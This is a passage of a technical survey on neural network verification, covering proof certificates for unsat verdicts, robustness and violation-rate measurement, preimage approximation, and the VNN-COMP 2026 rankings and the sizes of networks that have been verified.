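| violates it only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | correct with tolerance | full points, but no penalty for unsat verdicts |

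The input (1.00005, 0) now fails the check, while (1, 0), where y = 2, is correct with tolerance. Contradictory verdicts can still both earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer overturn a proof. The reference run also rounds, so an input extremely close to the threshold might be a counterexample under one version of the software but not another.

### A certificate for one case

Checking a single input cannot confirm an unsat verdict. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to return a proof with each unsat verdict, which a much simpler program can check.

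Take the true property y ≤ 2.5 on the small network, and the case where both ReLUs are active. With b for a ReLU's input and f for its output, the equations are

1. x1 + x2 − b1 = 0
2. x1 − x2 − b2 = 0
3. f1 + f2 − y = 0
4. b1 − f1 = 0
5. b2 − f2 = 0.

A counterexample also needs x1 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. Adding the five equations cancels most of the terms and leaves

2x1 − y = 0.

But 2x1 is at most 2 and y is at least 2.5, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0. This case contains no counterexample. The certificate consists of the five multipliers, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and a checker only has to repeat the addition and compare the limits.

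In general, the equations have the form AV = 0, where V lists the variables and each variable has a lower and an upper limit. Any solution satisfies wᵀAV = 0 for every vector of multipliers w. If some w makes wᵀAV negative for all values within the limits, no solution exists. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a w exists whenever there is no solution. The simplex method reaches its contradiction by adding multiples of the original equations, so the solver only needs to record those multiples to obtain w.

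### From one case to the whole query

A proof of the whole query is a tree with the same splits as the search and a certificate at every leaf. For the small network, three leaves are enough:

| Leaf | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU 1 inactive | f1 + f2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive | f1 + f2 − y = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
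| both active | 2x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The first two leaves use the limits f2 ≤ 2 and f1 ≤ 2. These depend on how a ReLU works and don't follow from linear equations alone, so the proof includes them as lemmas. The lemma for f2 ≤ 2 contains a multiplier vector that proves b2 ≤ 2 and a reference to the rule that a ReLU's output cannot exceed a nonnegative upper limit on its input.

The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query and that every split covers both states of a ReLU. It then checks each lemma against a fixed list of rules and evaluates the certificate at each leaf. If all checks succeed, the leaves cover every allowed input and none contains a counterexample.

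Marabou may tighten thousands of limits during a search, and storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues keep only two vectors per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its upper limit. When a limit changes, Marabou updates its vector so that the new limit can still be derived from the original ones.

### Proof sizes, checking times and trusted checkers

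Isac and colleagues tested proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 unsat. The checker rejected only 77 of the more than 1.46 million proof leaves, and it accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each rejected leaf unsat in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts on the other 16 queries were also correct, despite the faulty certificates.

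Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was on average 66.5% faster than solving the queries. The researchers had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, including some of its bounding methods, and these figures do not include any time lost by doing so. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which ran before proof production began.

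Large proofs often contain lemmas that aren't needed at any leaf. The 2025 paper *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* traces which facts each contradiction depends on and removes the rest. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the running time.

The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, so that the checker itself could be proved correct. A user then no longer has to trust Marabou's code or its rounding. But the proof still describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out counterexamples like those Jia and Rinard found in deployed programs.

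### Proofs from GPU verifiers

The fastest verifiers don't use Marabou's simplex method, so they need their own way to produce proofs. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) that verifiers return no evidence for unsat, even though the tools have more than 20,000 lines of code. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, one of the leading GPU verifiers.

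A checker could recompute a β-CROWN bound in exact arithmetic from the stored values of α and β, because the bound comes from a weighted combination of the network's constraints. It would also need certificates for the limits on the hidden neurons. The mathematics is less of an obstacle than the amount of data. One of the drone-controller proofs mentioned earlier involved 1.1 billion cases, and at one kilobyte per case its certificates would take up about a terabyte.

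Some verifiers first replace the network with a smaller, abstract one whose outputs cover those of the original. A proof must then show both that the abstract network satisfies the property and that its outputs cover the original's. Existing proof-producing verifiers can supply the first part, but methods for the second are still preliminary.

VNN-COMP 2026 did not require proofs for unsat verdicts. It accepted an unsat verdict unless another tool returned a valid counterexample, so confidence in the verdict still depended largely on testing and agreement between independently written verifiers.

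## Measuring robustness and counting violating inputs

A verifier can measure how close a network is to failing, and how many inputs violate the property, by answering a series of related queries. A single verdict of sat or unsat does not provide either measurement.

### The smallest change that breaks a property

Take the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the starting point (0, 0) and the property y ≤ 1. If each input can change by up to ε, the largest reachable y is 2ε, so a counterexample exists exactly when ε is above 0.5. A verifier can find this threshold by binary search, because enlarging the region never removes a counterexample:

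| Radius tested | Verdict | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | unsat | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | sat | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | sat | 0.5 and 0.625 |

Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001. If one of them times out, the range found so far is still valid.

A MILP solver can find the threshold in one step by making ε a variable and minimising it, subject to −ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε, y ≥ 1 and the usual encoding of the ReLUs. The minimum is 0.5. However, the neuron bounds have to cover every radius under consideration, so they are looser than the bounds for one small region.

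### Checking attacks and defences

An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that causes a misclassification, because a smaller one may exist. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far an attack's result was from the minimum on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier label it as each of the nine other digits. Each search started with the result of a strong gradient-based attack, and Reluplex then narrowed the range containing the smallest change to 0.001.

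Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. In these, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 per pixel and the true minimum averaged 0.038, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack was usually close, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. In those cases, gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum, and random starting steps did not help much.

Exact minima are more useful for judging defences. When attacks fail against a defended network, the network may be more robust, or the defence may only have made those attacks less effective. Carlini and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a network on the output of attacks. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Within the search's precision, no future attack can find smaller changes for those images. However,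 the minimum shrank in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%. The comparison leaves out every search that timed out, so the factor of 4.2 may not hold for the other images or for larger networks.

### Verified accuracy

Most evaluations fix a perturbation radius and report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because any image that the attack makes the network misclassify is not robust.

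Tjeng and colleagues used their MILP verifier to close this gap for several digit classifiers. The table shows each error rate under attack, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. A range means that some queries timed out.

| Network | Radius | Found by PGD | MILP result | Earlier proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
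| Two hidden layers | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| One hidden layer | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| Small convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Large convolutional | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| Small convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The first row gives the first exact result of this kind for a digit classifier at radius 0.1. PGD missed few counterexamples at that radius but many at 0.4. It was most likely to miss them when the smallest harmful change was close to the radius.

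Exact results can also show which of two networks is more robust. At radius 0.3, the earlier limits placed the small convolutional network between 22.70% and 35.03% and the large one between 19.70% and 41.98%, so either could have been more robust. The MILP results show that the large network is slightly more robust.

Unresolved images count against verified accuracy, so this measure depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. In the tests described earlier, BICCOS verified more images than β-CROWN on the same networks. Incomplete verifiers can understate robustness much more. On networks not trained for easy verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best radius such verifiers could prove was less than half the true minimum.

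Testing at a single radius also doesn't show how robustness varies between inputs. Finding the smallest harmful change for every test input gives the distribution of these minimums, and the share of inputs whose minimum is above ε is the robust accuracy at ε. For example, all three ACAS Xu test points in the earlier table are robust at radius 0.025, but only two are robust at 0.05.

### What share of the inputs violates a property?

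The smallest harmful change depends on the single nearest counterexample. A different measure is the violation rate, the share of allowed inputs that break the property. For the small network and the property y ≤ 1, three regions of the input square contain violations:

| ReLU states | Violation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| both active | x1 > 0.5 | 0.75 |
| only ReLU 1 active | x1 + x2 > 1 | 0.25 |
| only ReLU 2 active | x1 − x2 > 1 | 0.25 |

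The violating inputs cover 1.25 of a total area of 4, or 31.25%. For the property y ≤ 1.9, they cover about 2.6%, but a verifier returns sat for both properties.

A violation rate of zero does not prove a property. The network violates y < 2 only where x1 = 1, an edge of the square with no area, so the rate is zero, but a verifier would still return sat.

Counting is probably much harder than deciding. The class #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems, in which the task is to find how many certificates exist rather than whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. It would also give one for every problem in NP, since a certificate exists exactly when the count is above zero.

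Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that counting violating inputs is #P-hard for binarized networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved the same in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* for ReLU networks whose inputs have a fixed number of digits. Both proofs turn a logical formula into a network so that each satisfying assignment becomes exactly one violating input. Counting those inputs therefore also counts the satisfying assignments, and that is a standard #P-hard problem.

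### Counting for binarized networks

Baluta's group built a tool called NPAQ, which starts from a SAT encoding of the network. The encoding contains variables besides the inputs, and one input may be compatible with several settings of those other variables. NPAQ therefore counts distinct inputs rather than all solutions of the formula.

There can be far too many solutions to list, so NPAQ divides them at random into many small groups of roughly equal size. A SAT solver lists the solutions in one group, and NPAQ multiplies that count by the number of groups. If there are 1,024 groups and one contains 30 solutions, the estimate is 30,720. Repeating this with different random divisions makes a large error unlikely.

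With the default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Plain sampling cannot efficiently give such a guarantee when violations are rare. If one input in a billion violates the property, a million random inputs will almost certainly include no violations.

NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each, on networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. One test used digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. For 30 images per network, it counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels changed the classification:

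| Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels flipped | Exactly 5 pixels flipped | Timeouts at 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 |
| 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 |
| 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 |
| 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 |

The most accurate network looks the least robust at five pixels, but its average covers only the 13 images that NPAQ finished.

Baluta and colleagues also compared these networks with versions that had gone through adversarial training. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the trained version was estimated to have more violating inputs. But each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, so two counts must differ by a factor of more than 3.24 before the guarantee alone can rank them, and none of these did. The actual errors were probably smaller, since a much stricter tolerance changed the counts by less than 10% on three other queries, although it took 11 to 26 times as long.

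### Counting for ReLU networks

The exact method of Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary complete verifier to check whether each input box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the verifier finds only one of these, the whole box is either safe or violating. If it finds both, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half.

For the small network and y ≤ 1, the half of the square with x1 ≤ 0 is safe and every input with x1 > 0.5 is a violation, so after two splits the violation rate is known to be between 25% and 50%. Three more splits, on x2, lower the upper limit to 37.5%. These limits are certain, but the search never reaches the true rate of 31.25% exactly, because boxes cannot match the slanted lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 1. If the inputs are rounded to a fixed number of digits, the search can finish.

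The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, so the researchers also developed a randomised method, CountingProVe. It finds some violating inputs, splits the box at their median along one input dimension, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until an exact count is quick. After s splits, each violating input is still in the box with probability 1/2ˢ, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the correct total on average.

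To get a lower limit on the violation rate, CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^0.02 and takes the smallest result from 350 runs. By Markov's inequality, the reduced estimate from a single run exceeds the true rate with a probability of at most 2^−0.02. The smallest exceeds it only if all 350 do, which has a probability of at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. Each limit therefore has a confidence above 99%, and both hold with a confidence of at least 98.4%.

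| Network | Exact rate | Exact method, time | CountingProVe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 5 inputs | – | over 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| 10 inputs | – | over 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2-7, property 2 | – | over 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

The first three networks have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The two methods also used different verifiers, and only CountingProVe's ran on a GPU, so the times do not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

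One proposed use of counting violating inputs is to choose the safest of several networks that all violate a property. The ACAS Xu results are not precise enough to rank any two of the five networks in the main comparison, because the networks' intervals all include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%.

### Approximating the whole region

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to those outputs. The preimage of the violating outputs shows where the violations are and how common they are. Bound propagation can find part of a preimage without splitting. In the small network, each ReLU's output is at least as large as its input, so y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1. Every input with x1 > 0.5 therefore gives y > 1, which proves that at least 25% of the square violates y ≤ 1. Splitting on the first ReLU raises the proved share to 28.1%, and splitting on both gives the exact share, 31.25%.

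In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to larger networks with a tool called PREMAP2. It uses β-CROWN to compute the linear bounds and splits ReLUs where the proved region covers too little of the preimage. In one test, a small rectangle of a traffic-sign image could take any colours, and PREMAP2 had to find the colour patterns that left the classification unchanged. On a convolutional network, it covered 90% of these patterns within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the earlier version, PREMAP.

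PREMAP2 proves that every input in its region belongs to the preimage, but it estimates the region's size by sampling, so a coverage figure such as 90% is only an estimate. With 2,000 samples per case, the 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

A faster method gives a statistical guarantee for the region instead of a proof. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) trains decision trees on random inputs to find boxes that seem to lie inside the preimage. Its tool, RF-ProVe, then generally tests each box with about 1,380 new samples and keeps it only if all of them pass. A box with more than 0.5% of its inputs outside the preimage would pass with a probability below 0.1%. This guarantee applies to each box separately, so the chance of at least one bad box grows with the number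 tested. On two control tasks, leaving out this test raised the share of wrong inputs from 0.3% to about 3.5%.

The table compares the types of guarantee on VCAS, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks:

| Method | Guarantee for the region | Preimage covered | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | complete and correct | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | every input proved | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
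| RF-ProVe | statistical | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate preimages to train safety certificates, which are networks meant to show that a controlled system stays safe. Whole violating regions are more informative than single counterexamples, so training needs fewer rounds of verification.

### The assumed distribution of inputs

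A violation rate is a probability only if the inputs follow a known distribution. The figure of 31.25% assumes that every point in the square is equally likely. If x1 is never negative in practice, the rate doubles to 62.5%. If both inputs always stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the rate is zero.

Giving every possible image equal weight can be badly misleading, because most possible images look like noise. Baluta and colleagues studied digit classifiers with a backdoor, a pattern meant to make the network return a chosen digit. In one classifier, the pattern worked on 68.47% of test images but on only 5.76% of all possible images that contained it.

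Some methods accept other distributions. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes guaranteed bounds on a probability by splitting the input space, and PREMAP2 weights each sample. Björklund's group compared the two on a small network that predicts high incomes, using a statistical model of the population. The first method's bounds on the share of men predicted to have a high income were 67.8% and 68.8%. PREMAP2's average estimate was 69.5%, slightly above this range, probably because few of its samples fell where the population model puts most people.

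On a larger network with five inputs, PREMAP2 gave a range of 66.9% to 68.5% in about 33 seconds, while the guaranteed range was still 63.3% to 70.8% after ten minutes. Guaranteed limits become harder to compute as the number of inputs grows. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the computation needed for probabilistic branch-and-bound grows exponentially in high dimensions. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the inputs to neurons instead of the inputs to the network.

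An attacker does not choose inputs at random, so a low violation rate offers little protection if the attacker can find a violating input. The size of the smallest harmful change is the more relevant measure for that threat.

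## Competition results and the size of network that can be verified

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own tool against a few others. VNN-COMP runs many tools on the same queries under the same time limits. According to its website, it grew out of a 2019 workshop and was first held in 2020. In their report on the fifth edition, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the competition's aims as comparing tools fairly and encouraging developers to use standard interfaces.

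### Rules and scoring

The main ("regular") track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. A benchmark enters this track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Six other benchmarks went into an extended track. Each network is in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks, and each property is in VNN-LIB, the query language from the first section.

The organisers run all the tools on Amazon's cloud, where each team picks one of three machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, another has 32 processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third has 8 processors and an older GPU with 16 GB. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU and three on the one without a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. In the regular track, these ranged from 20 seconds per query for the SafeNLP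 text classifiers to 20 minutes for a large image classifier. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start, which was between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, and allow for it in the time limits.

A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets zero for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", and no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so the highest possible total in 2026 was 2,400.

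This scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however many queries it contains. One query in cersyve, a set of 12 queries about safety certificates for controllers, is worth 8.3 points of the final score, while one of the 1,080 SafeNLP queries is worth 0.09. A tool therefore gains more from handling many kinds of network than from solving many queries of one kind. Bright decided 2,048 queries but finished seventh, behind NNV, which decided 1,991, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, which decided 1,776.

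### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Programs could easily read VNN-LIB 1.0, but it had no precise syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Ladner and colleagues also list things the format could not express, such as linear constraints that combine several variables and properties that involve more than one run of a network.

Benchmark designers had to change their networks to work around these gaps. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about an aircraft-taxiing controller, compares the network's output with a linear function of its input. A 1.0 property could not relate inputs to outputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. In the power-grid benchmark, the network itself computes the sines and cosines that appear in the physical constraints.

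Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, strict types and nonlinear operations. One query can also refer to several networks, which helps with properties such as monotonicity. Monotonicity requires a larger input to give a larger output, so a verifier has to consider two runs of the same network at once.

Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in 2.0. One of those four, on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, was easy, with four tools finding counterexamples for all 50 queries. Results varied more on another, which involves 50 ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 queries, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

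### The 2026 ranking

The table shows the regular track. "Penalties" counts wrong verdicts together with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check.

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries decided | Sat | Unsat | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
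| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
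| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the queries. Of the 209 that it did not decide correctly, 190 came from five sets of image classifiers: 77 from small vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from a set of fully connected networks that the CORA team supplied, 23 from TinyImageNet and 22 from the networks that Kaulen trained to be provably robust.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, but the scores show no sign that this gave the tool an advantage. It scored the full 100 on 21 benchmarks, and the three on which it scored lower were all among those seven.

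α,β-CROWN led Vibecheck by 65.4 points, and more than half of that lead came from one benchmark of 45 queries on binarized traffic-sign classifiers. On that benchmark, it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No tool proved any property of these networks, although specialised SAT methods have done well on other binarized classifiers.

The vision-transformer result needs more caution. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported unsat for all 200 queries, at about one second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and took nearly a minute for some of them. Other tools had little chance of refuting ACT's verdicts, because the α,β-CROWN team, which created the benchmark, had removed the queries for which a strong attack could find a counterexample. The team warns in its description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Marabou's unsat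 verdicts on vision transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound. ACT's may still be correct, but nothing in the competition confirms them. Without ACT's verdicts, α,β-CROWN would have scored about 2,382 and Vibecheck about 2,313, so the first two places would not change.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the developers describe what they want and leave most of the programming to the AI.

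Vibecheck mostly uses familiar methods, namely bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and MILP. Its developers describe its GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result shows how quickly an AI coding tool, directed by experts in the field, can turn a decade of published methods into a competitive program. Bak and Wehbe also entered nnenum, which Bak has developed for years, and it finished eleventh.

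Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier, received no penalties in the regular track. It got all 100 verdicts right on SAT ReLU, where the correct answers are known. On SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples, it decided 53 of 60 queries without an error, while α,β-CROWN decided 59 and received its only penalty. These results are the same kind of evidence of soundness that exists for hand-written verifiers without proof output, and they have the same limits.

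### How much an attack and one round of bounds can do

Kaulen entered SuperSimple, the attack-and-bounds tool from the first section, to measure how well the simplest methods perform. It never splits a query into cases, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple still decided 1,551 queries, 46% of the total. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting matters mainly for proofs on these benchmarks.

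| Benchmark | SuperSimple, sat / unsat | α,β-CROWN, sat / unsat |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 29 / 120 | 29 / 121 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 126 / 21 | 127 / 25 |
| SafeNLP | 662 / 161 | 662 / 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 54 | 47 / 139 |
| ReluSplitter | 24 / 28 | 24 / 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 / 0 | 33 / 127 |

SuperSimple decided 46% of queries overall, but more than half of its verdicts came from SafeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks it decided 32%. The choice of queries also affects the result. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every query that plain CROWN could prove, so a tool without splitting had little chance of deciding the rest. By contrast, SuperSimple solves almost all of MalBeWare, so results on that benchmark no longer distinguish the best verifiers.

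### What wrong answers cost

One wrong verdict cancels 15 correct ones, and this penalty changed the ranking. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for deciding 963 SafeNLP queries correctly, but it lost 12,900 to 86 penalties. A negative total counts as a benchmark score of zero. Without those penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 89 on SafeNLP and taken third place from PyRAT by roughly one point. Eight more penalties reduced its SoundnessBench score to zero.

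A verifier can be penalised even when its reasoning is correct. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Agate received 955 penalties and finished with no points, even though the organisers accepted its 254 proofs.

Unsound methods can also earn points. SobolBox infers its unsat verdicts from sample points, without proving them. It received credit for nine such verdicts on cGAN, a benchmark about image generators, where no sound tool proved more than eight properties. In total, the organisers accepted 204 of its unsat verdicts and penalised it only twice, so its guesses were usually consistent with what other tools found.

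### Tuning, complementary strengths and computing cost

The scores reflect the skill of the people who configure the tools as well as the quality of the tools. Teams choose their own settings and may change them from one benchmark to the next. The NNV team, for example, chooses its first method according to the size of the network and its input, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings for every benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that teams in 2025 had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This rule limits tuning for individual queries but not for a type of network. Someone without the teams' experience may get much weaker results from the same program. Kaulen and Holger Hoos have worked on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically, and Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a goal for future competitions.

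A total score can also hide differences in which queries two tools solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, measures these differences in two ways. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it solves. Its Shapley value is the average number of queries it adds to those already solved, taken over every order in which the tools could be added. If two tools solve 100 queries each and 90 of these are the same, each tool has a marginal contribution of 10. Each has a Shapley value of 55, the average of the 100 queries it adds when it comes first and the 10 it adds when it comes second.

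By these measures, the best verifiers complemented one another and none was consistently ahead. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other could not. The 2026 totals suggest that the top tools complemented one another less. On 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks, no tool decided more queries than α,β-CROWN. The exceptions were the disputed vision transformers and TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck was ahead by one query.

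The lower rankings can change with the scoring method. In 2025, NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place under an alternative scheme that the organisers considered.

The time limits in the competition's regular track add up to 132 hours for each tool. To reduce their cloud bill, the organisers have published the evaluation software so that teams can test their entries on their own servers first. Kaulen, Matthias König and Hoos have studied when a branch-and-bound search should stop early, since a query that times out uses its full time limit without returning a result.

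### How the size record has moved

The table lists the networks that complete verifiers have handled. The 2017 results come from Reluplex and from Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, and the 2026 results come from α,β-CROWN.

| Year | Network | Size | Inputs | What may change | Decided | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | 5 | wide ranges of flight states | 166 of 171 | seconds to days |
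| 2017 | MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 ReLUs | 784 | every pixel, by up to 0.1 | all test images | 3.5 s on average |
| 2026 | ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 13,000 parameters | 5 | wide ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 | limit 116 s |
| 2026 | Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 3,072 | every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 | limit 100 s |
| 2026 | CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | every pixel | 160 of 200 | limit 100 s |
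| 2026 | TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million parameters | 9,408 | every pixel | 177 of 200 | limit 100 s |
| 2026 | VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 | 9–26 s for 15 queries, about 18 min for 3 |

Progress is clearest when verifiers are tested on the same networks. In 2017, Reluplex spent 110 hours on the first ACAS Xu property and left four of the 45 networks undecided. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved the property for all 45, typically in about two seconds each, though on much faster hardware.

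VGG-16, an image classifier for the ImageNet dataset, is the largest network in the competition. Bak proposed it in 2022 to push verifiers towards larger networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. All four tools proved the same 15 properties in about a minute or less each, and α,β-CROWN took more than 17 minutes on each of the other three properties.

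The benchmark authors removed the easy queries from the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, so a verifier could probably settle a larger share of an ordinary sample of test images than the table shows for them.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

Several factors affect how hard a network is to verify more than its parameter count does. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 query and only 61.5% of the transformer queries.

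One factor is how many input values can change. If only one pixel of an image varies, only three input values change, and most ReLUs in the network will probably keep the same state throughout. Some VGG-16 queries allow every input value to change, but their radius is presumably small enough that most ReLUs still keep the same state. The networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. α,β-CROWN decided all 32 of the benchmark's queries, taking at most about eight seconds on each, and even SobolBox got them all right by sampling.

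Parameters are also a poor measure of the number of ReLUs, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in an image. The second layer of VGG-16 has about 37,000 parameters and 3.2 million ReLUs. The network's first fully connected layer has 103 million parameters, three quarters of the total, but only 4,096 ReLUs.

The size of network that can be verified also depends on the functions inside it. The vision transformers multiply values together and use softmax, and both operations are harder to bound tightly than a ReLU. Their designers had already kept them shallow and narrow, and had replaced one standard type of layer with a simpler one, to make verification feasible.

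Small networks can be hard to verify if the property covers a large region. One network in the competition has only 275 parameters and six inputs. It combines a controller with a model of a small drone, and the property to prove is that the controller will stabilise the drone from any starting state in a given range. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties, and both solved all 80 queries. On the CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, no tool decided more than 152 of 180 queries within the short time limit of 30 seconds.

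### Training extends the reach

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets can be verified partly because of how they were trained. The α,β-CROWN team used CROWN bounds during training, so the networks learned weights for which those bounds are fairly tight. Tjeng and colleagues saw a similar benefit in 2017, when training for provable robustness left few unstable ReLUs in their largest digit classifier. The sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to how large a network can be verified if it was not trained with verification in mind.

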